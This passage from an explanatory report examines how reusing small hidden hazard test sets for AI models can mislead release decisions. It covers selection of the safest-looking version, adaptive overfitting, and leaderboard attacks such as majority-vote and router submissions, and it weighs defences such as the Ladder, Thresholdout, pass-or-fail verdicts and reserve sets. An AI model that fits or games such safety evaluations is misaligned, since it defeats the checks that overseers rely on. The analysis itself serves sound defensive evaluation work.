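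Shared luck largely cancels out in a paired comparison, but not when the evaluator compares each version with a fixed threshold. Suppose two versions are exactly at a danger threshold, and the test wrongly clears each 5% of the time. Independent tests would wrongly clear both 0.25% of the time, but if the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 1.2%. If the test wrongly clears one version, it has about a 24% chance of wrongly clearing the other. A long record of passes on the same set is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than the same record on different sets.

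### More tests, more errors

An evaluator who runs 12 independent tests on unchanged versions, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, because $1-0.95^{12}\approx0.46$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the tests are one-sided, the chance falls to about 27%. But the average number of false alarms is 0.6 in both cases, so when any occur, there are more of them if the tests are correlated, about 2.2 on average compared with 1.3 for independent tests.

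The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 12 tests, each would have to use an error rate of 0.42% instead of 5%. This raises the minimum detectable difference by about a third, so the evaluator would need about 75% more questions to keep the same power.

Whether the correction makes sense depends on which error the 5% refers to. If the evaluator is looking for rises in hazard knowledge, the 5% limits false alarms, and lowering it produces more misses, which are the more serious mistake. The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of tests. If hazard knowledge has risen in all 12 versions and each independent test has 80% power, the evaluator has a 93% chance of missing at least one rise.

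If the evaluator instead presumes that each version is dangerous until its score shows otherwise, the 5% caps the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous version. With twelve versions exactly at the threshold, the evaluator would wrongly clear at least one 46% of the time, and a developer needs only one cleared version to have a model to release. The correction is therefore worth making here, even though it lowers the maximum passing score on the 67-question test described earlier from 26 correct answers to 22.

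### Choosing the version that looks safest

On most benchmarks, developers want a high score, and the leading entry tends to have been lucky. On a hazard test, they want a low one. Suppose a developer tests $k$ equally capable versions on the same $n$ questions and releases the one with the lowest score. If the true score is $p$ and the versions' errors have a correlation of $r$, the released version's score will on average be about

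$$p - e_k\sqrt{1-r}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $e_k$ is the average size of the largest of $k$ random draws from a standard normal curve. For twenty versions, $e_k$ is 1.87. With a true score of 40% and 50 questions, the lowest score is about 13 points too low if the errors are independent and about 9 points too low if they have a correlation of 0.5. A version that really knows 40% of the subject would typically be released with a score of 27% or 31%.

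The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for other numbers of versions with the same true score.

| Versions tested | 50 questions, independent errors | 50 questions, correlation of 0.5 | 200 questions, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 12.9 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 12.3 | 6.1 |

This can happen without anyone cheating. A developer might train twenty candidates with different mixtures of safety data, find them equally useful to customers, and reasonably choose the one with the lowest hazard score. An outside evaluator can't correct for that selection without knowing how many candidates the developer tested.

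If the candidates' true scores differ, part of the chosen version's low score is real. For example, if the true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, about the same as the chance variation specific to each version at a correlation of 0.5, then about half of the gap between the chosen version and the average is real.

Collecting more answers from the chosen version can't fully correct the error, because these 50 questions may suit that version unusually badly. Testing it on fresh questions removes the bias, since the developer didn't use them to choose it.

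### When developers react to the scores

The twenty candidates existed before anyone saw a score. For $k$ versions fixed in advance like this, there is a simple guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that any one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The chance that at least one of $k$ scores is off by that much can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is $2ke^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. This step is called the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a permitted failure rate $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

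$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50 questions, we can be 95% confident that every score is within 19 percentage points of its true value if one version is tested, 26 points if 20 are tested and 33 points if 1,000 are tested. These margins are wider than the intervals calculated earlier because the inequality must hold for any true score. They grow slowly with the number of versions, $k$, because $k$ appears only inside a logarithm.

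The guarantee fails once a developer uses earlier scores to decide what to build next, because later versions then depend on the particular questions in the set. The same problem arises in research when scientists choose their analysis after looking at the data. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) cites Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who call this the "garden of forking paths" and argue that it is a main reason why published findings are often false.

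*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) shows by counting how much the guarantee weakens. A score on 50 questions can take 51 values, from 0 to 50. A developer who follows a fixed rule for responding to scores might build a different second version for each possible first score, then a different third version for each possible pair of scores, and so on. The full tree of possible versions doesn't depend on the questions, so the union bound applies to the whole tree, even though the versions actually built do depend on them.

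For five versions, the tree contains about 6.9 million possibilities, and the guaranteed margin on 50 questions widens from 23 points to 44. For ten versions, the margin is 63 points, which guarantees nothing about a score near 50%. The margin grows roughly like $\sqrt{k\ln(n+1)/n}$, so the number of versions, $k$, is now outside the logarithm.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that comes close to this limit. It works on a test with yes-or-no answers, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the subject:

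1. Fill in $k$ answer sheets at random, submit them all and note the scores.
2. Keep the sheets that got at least half of the answers right.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept sheets gave, and submit the result as the final sheet.

Each kept sheet agrees with the answer key slightly more than half the time, purely by luck. The majority vote combines these small agreements into a larger one, and the final sheet beats 50% by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. On a set of 50 questions, 50 random sheets bring the final score to roughly 70%. On 4,000 questions, 50 sheets would bring it to only about 52.5%. The final sheet would score 50% on fresh questions, because its answers are still guesses.

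A model developer wouldn't submit random answers, but would ordinarily keep the changes that seem to work and combine them. Suppose a model gets 20 of 50 withheld questions right, and its safety team tries twenty small training changes. Each change flips the answer to one of the 50 questions, and is as likely to gain a right answer as to lose one. The team keeps the ten changes that lowered the score and applies them together. Some of these changes affect the same question, so if their effects persist, the combined version loses about eight right answers and its score falls from 40% to about 24%. But across the wider population of questions, each change gains as many right answers as it loses, so the model knows as much as before.

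### Why popular benchmarks have held up

If the worst case were typical, the best-known benchmarks in machine learning would have become useless long ago. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked two of them, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which are collections of labelled pictures on which researchers had been tuning image-recognition models for almost a decade. The team repeated the original steps for collecting and labelling pictures as closely as they could, producing 10,000 new test images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They then ran dozens of published models on both the old and new images.

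Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because their designers had seen more results on the old images. Instead, the later models tended to lose less. The order of the models hardly changed, and a model that was one point better on the old images was on average 1.1 points better on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

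Recht and colleagues think that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost the same as they had on the original ImageNet test set. A cleaner experiment would have split one large collection at random and kept half of it hidden for years, but they knew of no such split for either benchmark.

During a Kaggle contest, teams see their scores on a public part of the test data, but the final ranking depends on a private part that Kaggle scores and doesn't report until the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. If teams had overfitted, their public scores would have been higher than their private ones.

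They found little sign of overfitting. In the 34 contests that scored simple accuracy, the average gaps were centred on zero and mostly within 2 points of it. The entries with the highest public scores were the most likely to be overfitted, but even there the effect was usually less than 1 point. One contest had received more than 35,000 submissions.

One explanation, offered by Mania, Miller and colleagues in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models resemble each other. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have matched on 62%. For two models of average accuracy, that is a correlation of about 0.6. Testing similar models creates fewer separate opportunities for a misleading score to arise by chance. Mania and colleagues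 calculate that this similarity lets researchers test about four times as many fixed models on ImageNet with the same guarantee.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the number of tests needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 possible labels, so random guesses are almost always wrong and an attacker learns little from each score. The paper's best practical attack on ImageNet started from a good model and gained only about 3 points in 5,000 tests.

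Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements on the previous best result and ignore small fluctuations. This limits how much information about the test set can influence later models.

### How much of this applies to 50 questions

The reassuring studies used much larger test sets, such as the 50,000 images behind the original ImageNet scores. Mania and colleagues calculate that, even without allowing for similarity between models, researchers could test about 257,000 fixed models on that many images and have 95% confidence that every score was within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Fifty questions are too few to give that level of precision and confidence for even one model.

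In the worst-case formula, error depends on the ratio of tests to questions. Twenty versions tested on 50 questions give the same ratio as 20,000 models tested on ImageNet. A small hazard set can therefore reach a risky level of reuse after far fewer tests than a large benchmark.

In the Kaggle study, five of the 34 accuracy contests had unusually large gaps between public and private scores, and three of those five had very small test sets. One had a public set of 90 examples, and the other two had private sets of 100 and 209. The fourth contest had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so its effective size was also small. The fifth did not split its data at random.

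Roelofs and colleagues don't count any of the five as adaptive overfitting. With only 100 examples, chance in which examples were drawn can move the average score of all entries by several points, so such contests are poor evidence for or against adaptive overfitting. They tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. Hazard sets are far smaller, so the study offers little reassurance about them.

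Similarity between models should still help, and successive versions from one developer may be more alike than the 66 ImageNet models were. But similarity reduces only the chance error specific to each version. The more alike two versions are, the larger the share of their error they have in common, and similarity does not reduce the effect of that shared error on a threshold test.

Having many possible answers helps much less on a hazard test. It makes right answers hard to find by trial and error, but a developer who wants a low score needs wrong answers, and more options mean more wrong answers. Even when the aim is a high score, Feldman and colleagues advise counting only the questions whose answers are still uncertain. If a model reliably gets 20 of 50 questions right and can't answer another 10, the relevant size is closer to the remaining 20 than to 50.

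Limiting how often a set is used is a better protection. An outside evaluator may run a hazard set on only a few versions a year, and a developer that sees only the results for released models has little to react to. But a developer that owns the set, as OpenAI does with two of the sets it uses, can run it on every intermediate version it trains.

### Ten thousand scores from 100 tasks

The private set of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the puzzle benchmark, is a small hidden set that was heavily reused. Its 100 tasks stayed the same from 2019. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that four competitions used those tasks for their running leaderboards and gave participants about 10,000 scores. Chollet and colleagues call this a significant risk of overfitting, since each score could reveal a tiny amount about the hidden tasks. ARC Prize (2024) used the milder phrase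 "some risk" when it announced that year's winners.

The best private score on ARC rose only from about 21% in 2020 to 34% in 2023, which suggests that repeated submissions didn't easily give the answers away. There were about a hundred times as many tests as questions, and Hardt and Recht's worst-case guarantee stops being useful once the two numbers are equal. But the answer to an ARC task is a grid of up to 900 cells with ten possible values in each, so random guesses would almost never be right and the majority-vote attack would have nothing to combine. The scores also went to many separate teams.

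In 2024 the best score on the private set jumped to 55.5%, and the leading system on the semi-private set reached 53.6%. Comparing the two can't show whether overfitting inflated the private scores by 10 points or not at all. With 100 tasks in each set, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −12 to +16 points. The two systems were also different, the sets may not have been equally hard, and entrants on the semi-private leaderboard could use about 1,000 times as much computing power.

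Chollet and colleagues proposed enlarging the hidden sets and using one for running scores and another only for the final ranking. The hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2 are only slightly larger, so most of the added protection comes from giving entrants no feedback on the final set before the ranking.

### Separate scores for separate subjects

Separate biology, chemistry and cyber scores give a developer more numbers to react to than a single total does. Allouah and Duchi (2026) study how much this matters in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*

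On a leaderboard that shows only the best total so far, a new version reveals something only if it sets a record. With several subjects, a version can be the best in one respect without having the best total. One of Allouah and Duchi's examples can be recast as three versions on a hazard test, where the developer wants low scores:

| Version | Biology | Cyber | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
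| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If the leaderboard shows only the lowest average, the developer learns nothing new from version 3. If it also shows the lowest score in each subject, the developer sees version 3's new best score in cyber, which may be partly luck. Different weightings of the subjects can each have a different leader, so showing the leader for each weighting can let the developer learn something about the questions from many more versions.

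Allouah and Duchi ask how many questions a test needs to keep an accurate record of the best version under every possible weighting, even if the developer reacts to the results in the worst possible way. For any fixed number of subjects, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of versions, $k$. Once the number of subjects reaches a certain multiple of $\log k$, it grows with $\sqrt{k}$. Between these two cases, the number of extra questions needed rises exponentially with the number of subjects. Going from 100 versions to 10,000 would double a requirement that grows with $\log k$ but multiply one that grows with $\sqrt{k}$ by ten.

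These figures assume that the evaluator uses the best reporting method, which may include adding random noise to the scores. Publishing exact scores can require a number of questions proportional to $k$ itself. Naming only the leading version doesn't avoid the $\sqrt{k}$ requirement.

To see whether the problem could arise on real tests, Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten subjects or tasks each. They used recorded answers, so they could score thousands of artificial models without running any. For each benchmark, they set some questions aside for planning and repeatedly divided the rest at random into a reused part, which gave the attacker feedback, and a held-out part twice as large. The attack then worked as follows:

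1. Pick two good models that tend to fail on different questions.
2. Create thousands of routers, each of which sends every question to one of the two models by a fixed random rule.
3. Submit the routers and keep the ones that the feedback shows to be doing well.
4. Build a final router that sends each question to the model chosen by most of the kept routers.

This repeats the majority-vote attack with real models in place of random answers. Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. In the first, the attacker saw a router's total only when that total set a new record. In the second, the attacker saw a router's score in every subject unless some earlier submission was at least as good in all of them and better in at least one. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, and they repeated it 250 times with different splits.

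Each gap below is the 90th percentile, over the 250 trials, of the difference in percentage points between the best score published from the reused questions and the best score on the held-out questions. A false winner is a final router that came first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Reused questions | Gap, total only | Gap, subject scores | False winners, total only | False winners, subject scores |
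|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 204 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56% | 93% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,278 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61% | 100% |
| HELM Lite | 2,721 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |

Subject scores made the attack more successful on all four benchmarks because they gave the attacker more feedback than totals did. On LiveBench, the attacker saw the results of about 529 random routers on average with subject scores and about two with totals. No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial, so every apparent win was false.

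Part of each gap comes from chance rather than the attack. If scores were near 50%, two random sets of 204 and 408 questions would differ by more than 7 points about one time in ten by chance alone. LiveBench's figure for totals is close to 7 points. On a set of that size, which is typical of the larger hazard sets, the extra 3.3 points that came with subject scores are a more informative comparison.

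A hazard report with separate biology, chemistry and cyber scores gives a developer this richer feedback, because the developer can calculate any weighting of the three. However, three subjects are few, and for a fixed number of subjects the required test size still grows only logarithmically with the number of versions. The risk is also smaller if the evaluator compares versions on only one subject at a time. With three subjects and improvements of at least 10 points, at most 31 versions in a row can set a new best score in some subject. A finer breakdown, such as a separate score for each of OpenAI's four biological sets, would give the developer more information.

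Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development. Their attacker set out to exploit the feedback and made thousands of submissions, far more than an outside hazard evaluator would normally allow. Measuring the everyday effect would require tracing which results guided each later model, then checking whether the apparent gains held up on fresh questions.

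## Limiting what each test reveals

A developer who never sees the questions can fit a model to them only by using the test results, so an evaluator can make a set last for more tests by reporting less. (Access tiers and secure hardware are meant to stop people from seeing the questions.) Statisticians have calculated how many questions each kind of report requires, but they designed most of their methods for thousands of examples, and the methods give little protection to a set as small as a hazard test.

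### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It needs a hidden test set and a step size $\eta$. They state it for error rates, where lower is better, so it carries over directly to a hazard test on which the developer wants a low score:

1. Score the new version on the hidden questions.
2. If the score is more than $\eta$ below the last reported figure, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and report it.
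3. Otherwise, report the old figure again.

With the Ladder, the developer sees only the best score so far, and that figure changes only when a new version beats it by a set step. If the step is 5 points, the figure can change only about 20 times, however many versions the developer submits, so small fluctuations reveal almost nothing. After $k$ submissions on $n$ questions, the reported figure is very likely to be within an amount proportional to $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the best true score. This bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions, which is the Ladder's main advantage over publishing every score.

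The cube root is a disadvantage on small sets because halving the error takes about eight times as many questions, compared with four times for a single test. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces this to between five and six times by adding randomness. For twelve tests and a total error of 20 points, Blum and Hardt's theorem still requires several thousand questions. The requirement also grows in proportion to the number of accounts that receive separate feedback, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). That would matter if several teams at one company each had their own Ladder and shared their feedback. Allouah and Duchi showed that reporting results for several subjects also weakens the protection.

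Blum and Hardt also offer a version with no step size to choose. It reports a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. When they reran a Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions this way, only two entries in the final top ten changed places. If two model versions disagree on ten of 50 hazard questions, the new one must get at least four fewer right for its score to be reported, and an equally capable version would do that by luck 17% of the time. Blum and Hardt call this rule mainly heuristic because it doesn't correct for the number of tests or for a developer who reacts to them.

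On a hazard test, the Ladder also conceals the most important result, which is a new version scoring far higher than the last. In that case the Ladder repeats the old low figure. An evaluator could report the Ladder's figure to the developer but would have to act on the real score. Alternatively, the evaluator could reverse the Ladder so that it reports only clear new highs.

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use two data sets, one open to the developer and one withheld. Their method, Thresholdout, also needs a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget. Each test then works as follows:

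1. Score the model on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, which itself includes some noise, report the open score.
3. If they differ by more, report the withheld score plus noise and deduct one from the budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

As long as the scores agree, the developer learns only that they agree. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's data. Here the noise conceals the influence of any one question. If the withheld set is large enough, there is a stated probability that every answer given before the budget runs out is close to the true score.

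The theorem requires a set far larger than any hazard set. For twelve tests, a 10-point error, 95% confidence and a budget of one, it requires about a million withheld questions. Its constants are loose, but better constants wouldn't make a small set large enough. On a 50-question set, one question changes the score by 2 points. Hiding that change as thoroughly as the proof requires for a 10-point error would mean adding noise with a standard deviation of about 28 points to a single reported score.

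The budget shrinks whenever the open and withheld scores differ, for whatever reason. If a hazard evaluator used the public WMDP questions as the open set, and they were easier than the withheld ones, the evaluator could exhaust the budget without any overfitting.

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) compares noise-adding methods with the simplest alternative, splitting the data and using a fresh piece for each analysis. Even with the paper's tighter guarantees, adding noise did better only when both the data set and the number of analyses were large. The paper's own method, Guess and Check, accepts an estimate and margin from any source and releases them if a hidden set confirms them. Each failed check widens the later margins. In the paper's experiments, the method did far better than the worst-case bounds, but it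 also requires splitting the data in two, which is hardly practical with only 50 questions.

### Pass or fail

An evaluator can limit what each test reveals to the developer by reporting only "pass" or "fail". In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019), Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues describe a system they built around this idea. It tests every new version of a model automatically and calculates how many examples the tests need.

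The calculation counts the models that a developer could reach, as Hardt and Recht did for exact scores, but each test now has only two possible results. There are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on up to 2,048 possible twelfth versions, which makes 4,095 in all. If $N$ is the number of models, $\varepsilon$ the permitted error and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure, the union bound requires

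$$2N e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n} \le \delta, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With an error of 10 points and 95% confidence, the denominator is 0.02 and $2N/\delta$ is $40N$. One test has $N=1$ and needs $\ln(40)/0.02$, or about 185 questions. Twelve freely adaptive pass-or-fail tests have $N=4{,}095$ and need about 600.

Renggli and colleagues also describe an arrangement that needs fewer questions, in which the evaluator replaces the set as soon as one chosen verdict occurs. For a hazard test, that could be the first alarm. Until then the developer has heard only "no alarm", so only one version is possible at each step. Twelve tests then have $N=12$ and need about 310 questions. The count is the same if the developer hears nothing until all twelve tests are over.

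The table compares these arrangements with fuller reports. The last two columns show the error, in percentage points, that the bounds permit on smaller sets.

| What the developer learns | Questions for a 10-point error | Error with 50 questions | Error with 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 185 | 19 | 10 |
| Twelve tests, stopping at the first alarm | 310 | 25 | 12 |
| Twelve tests, pass or fail each time | 600 | 35 | 17 |
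| Twelve tests, the Ladder with 2-point steps | 2,400 | 57 | 30 |
| Twelve tests, a fresh part of the bank each time | 3,700 in all | 88 | 44 |
| Twelve tests, exact score each time | 4,850 | 69 | 39 |

With 50 questions and twelve pass-or-fail tests, a score of 40% guarantees only that the true score is between about 5% and 75%, a range too wide to be of much use in judging danger.

These worst-case bounds hold for any true score and any way of reacting to the verdicts, including deliberate attempts to fit the set. The ordinary reuse studied on Kaggle and ImageNet did much less damage than they allow. The figures are also high partly because they rely on Hoeffding's inequality. Using the normal curve instead would lower the three pass-or-fail figures from 185, 310 and 600 to about 96, 205 and 480.

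Comparing two versions takes more questions, because the difference can range from −100 to +100 points. Twelve adaptive verdicts on differences would need about 2,400 questions instead of 600. But successive versions often agree, and Renggli and colleagues use a sharper inequality that takes advantage of this. If the versions never disagree on more than 20% of questions, the sharper inequality gives a requirement of about 555.

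### Testing budgets

The same formula gives the number of tests a set can support before the owner should retire it. With a 10-point error and 95% confidence, 200 questions support only one test. With 300, the owner can run three adaptive pass-or-fail tests, or ten if testing stops at the first alarm. With 400, the owner can run six adaptive tests, or 74 if testing stops at the first alarm. Renggli and colleagues' system counts the tests automatically and raises a "new testset alarm" when the set can support no more.

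They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical because a few engineers can label that many pictures or sentences in a day at two seconds each, but virology questions take longer than that to write.

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes a sequel that gives developers a little more information. Developers use an open set for everyday work. The system compares the model's score on that set with its score on a hidden set and reports which of several bands the gap falls into. For ten models, an error of 1 point and a 1% chance of failure, using a fresh hidden set for each model would take 380,000 examples, while a meter with five bands takes 108,000. For a 10-point error, the figures fall to 3,800 and 1,080.

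Hubis and colleagues can further reduce the number of questions needed by letting the meter's needle move only upwards, so that it shows the largest gap so far. For twelve tests at a 10-point error and 95% confidence, their formulas give about 1,160 questions for the ordinary five-band meter and 620 for the one-way meter. The one-way meter needs hardly more questions than a pass-or-fail result. OpenAI could treat its own biology questions as the open set, and an outside evaluator could use a one-way meter to warn the company when its internal scores had become unreliable.

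### Sharing an error rate among planned tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of ever clearing a dangerous version equally among the planned tests, but the shares can differ. For example, a release decision may warrant a larger share than a check on an experimental version. Statisticians call the permitted error rate alpha, and dividing it over a series of tests is called alpha spending.

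The table applies this to the 67-question test with a 50% threshold. The last column is the chance of clearing a model whose true score is 35%.

| Plan | Most right answers allowed | Chance of clearing |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 26 | 78% |
| Twelve versions fixed in advance, equal shares | 22 | 41% |
| Twelve versions fixed in advance, half of the 5% for the release decision | 25 for the release decision, 21 for the others | 70% and 31% |
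| Twelve adaptive pass-or-fail tests, equal shares over all 4,095 possible models | 16 | 3% |

Giving half of the error rate to the release decision recovers most of the test's power for that decision. With a set this small, full protection against a developer who adapts to each verdict would mean that even a model well below the threshold almost never passes. The evaluator can return to the second row's cutoff of 22 by retiring the set the first time a model passes.

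Holm's method leaves less of the error rate unused when all the results arrive together. It tests the strongest of twelve results at one twelfth of 5%, the next at one eleventh, and so on until a result falls short. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea to results that arrive one at a time. When a version passes, its share of the error rate goes to later tests. This is safe because the 5% limits the chance of making any mistake. If the pass was correct, its share went unused, and if it was wrong, the mistake has already happened.

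Feng and colleagues, four of whom worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, wanted to let makers of medical software update their products without collecting new test patients each time. They simulated a developer who tried to overfit a test set of 100 cases with 50 successive harmful changes. When the evaluator tested each change at a 10% error rate without accounting for the others, at least one passed in 75% of the simulations. Methods that shared the error rate across the changes kept this to 10%.

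A second simulation had 800 cases and 15 tests of mostly useful changes. With equal shares, two changes passed on average, compared with 4.5 when the shares were recycled. With the best method, 5.5 passed, but the developer had to specify an updating procedure in advance. Recycling helps most when many versions pass early, which is unlikely with small hazard sets.

### Tests that can stop at any time

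Checking an ordinary interval repeatedly raises its real error rate. This happens under Epstein's rule of adding medical questions until the interval clears the threshold. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured the effect by ranking six simulated models of equal ability. With 200 checks per run and a nominal error rate of 5%, the usual methods made a mistake in 30% to 51% of runs. A method designed for continuous monitoring made one in 1.6% of runs.

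Such methods can treat the test as a bet against the claim that the model is dangerous. Take the 50% threshold again, with 35% as the alternative. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each question. After $k$ right answers out of $n$, it equals

$$E = \left(\frac{0.35}{0.50}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.65}{0.50}\right)^{n-k}$$

Each right answer multiplies the stake by 0.7 and each wrong one by 1.3. If the true score is 50%, these factors average 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a stake in a fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An evaluator who clears the model as soon as the stake reaches 20 will therefore wrongly clear a 50% model at most 5% of the time. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) applies the same inequality to the monitoring of risk decisions.

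A model that gets everything wrong passes after 12 questions, and one with a true score of 20% passes after about 23 on average. The questions the evaluator doesn't ask stay secret. But the standard is stricter for models nearer the threshold. A model that is asked all 67 questions must get 23 or fewer right to pass, while the fixed test allows 26.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related tool, the confidence sequence, to stop language-model benchmarks early. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true score. Using one would also repair Epstein's rule. *Rank Confidence Sequences* found that much less evaluation was needed when most models were far from the decision boundary. Certifying which of 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation.

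These methods allow repeated looks at the results as new questions come in, but the bet is no longer fair if a developer has built a version in response to earlier results on the same 67 questions.

### Reuse, retirement and reserve sets

Because the guarantees are weak at 50 or 100 questions, owners of small sets rely mostly on simple rules. The ARC Prize Foundation tells providers that its evaluations are "not a development tool" and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of testing to guide their improvements. It scores each configuration from a single run and replaces its tasks about once a year. It also limits its main leaderboard to trusted providers. Commercial providers must earn more than $10 million a month, which the foundation reasons gives them a commercial incentive to build models that work beyond the benchmark.

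That last safeguard would work poorly for hazard tests. Customers notice if a model that scored well on puzzles can't reason, but few would notice if a model's low weapons score came from overfitting. The single-run rule isn't worth copying unchanged either. The policy lists it next to a cost limit of $10,000 per run, so it may exist mainly to save money. A hazard evaluator can collect ten answers per question and still report one verdict, which improves precision without revealing more to the developer.

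Retiring a test set after a fixed number of tests is easy to enforce if the owner announces the number before the first test. In both of the ease.ml systems, developers can have the old test set for their own work once it has been used the permitted number of times. Doing the same with hazard questions would give developers dangerous material. An owner could still give a retired set to a developer's safety team under the controls that already apply when OpenAI and Anthropic run the Virology Capabilities Test themselves, as long as nobody then uses the set for release decisions.

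Kaggle decides its final rankings on private test data, which is a precedent for a reserve set. A hazard evaluator could run routine tests on a working set and open the reserve only for major decisions, such as releasing a much stronger model or removing a safeguard. It makes sense to list those decisions early, because any surprising result will look like a good reason to open the reserve. Once a developer responds to a result from the reserve, those questions become part of the working set.

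With 50 reserve questions and a 50% threshold, a model must get 18 or fewer right to pass at the 5% level. A model with a true score of 35% would pass about 62% of the time. The reserve result has no adaptive bias but is imprecise, so a failure should lead to further study before anyone treats it as proof of danger.

None of this works if the people who train the model also run the test. Renggli and colleagues separate an integration team, which holds the test set, from a development team, which receives the verdicts, but they admit that the same people may fill both roles in practice. A company that owns its hazard set would have to create that separation internally, and outsiders would have to trust that it had done so.

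### What secrecy costs

A developer told only that a model version failed can't tell whether the cause was its knowledge of virology, its knowledge of chemistry or a faulty grader. Hubis and colleagues acknowledge that developers may lose track of how an individual version performed when the one-way meter doesn't move. Feng and colleagues note that developers often want more detail than a verdict. In hazard testing, missing detail affects safety directly, because a team that doesn't know which knowledge caused the failure may remove the wrong material or make the model refuse harmless questions.

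If the evaluator also names one of eight subjects when reporting a failure, a test has nine possible outcomes instead of two, and twelve adaptive tests need about 1,400 questions instead of 600. But if the evaluator retires the set at the first alarm, explaining the failure requires no extra questions, because no later test will use that set. The developer can then receive subject scores and a description of the failures, limited only by how dangerous the details are. For a small set, retiring at the first alarm is probably the best compromise, although every alarm, even a false one, uses up a set.

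Outsiders lose more than developers do when a test's published result is only "pass" or "fail". They can't tell whether a passing model scored 5% or just under the limit, and they can't spot answer-key errors like those that went unnoticed for so long in FrontierMath. Even at the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes scores, the independent academic panel reviews the policy and general approach but not every individual result.

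An auditor can see everything without weakening the statistical guarantee, as long as nothing the auditor learns reaches the developer. Renggli and colleagues' system supports this with a setting that emails the verdicts to a third party. The evaluator can also publish exact scores for every version once the set is retired, but the developer may have released the models long before then, so any wrongly cleared model could be discovered too late.
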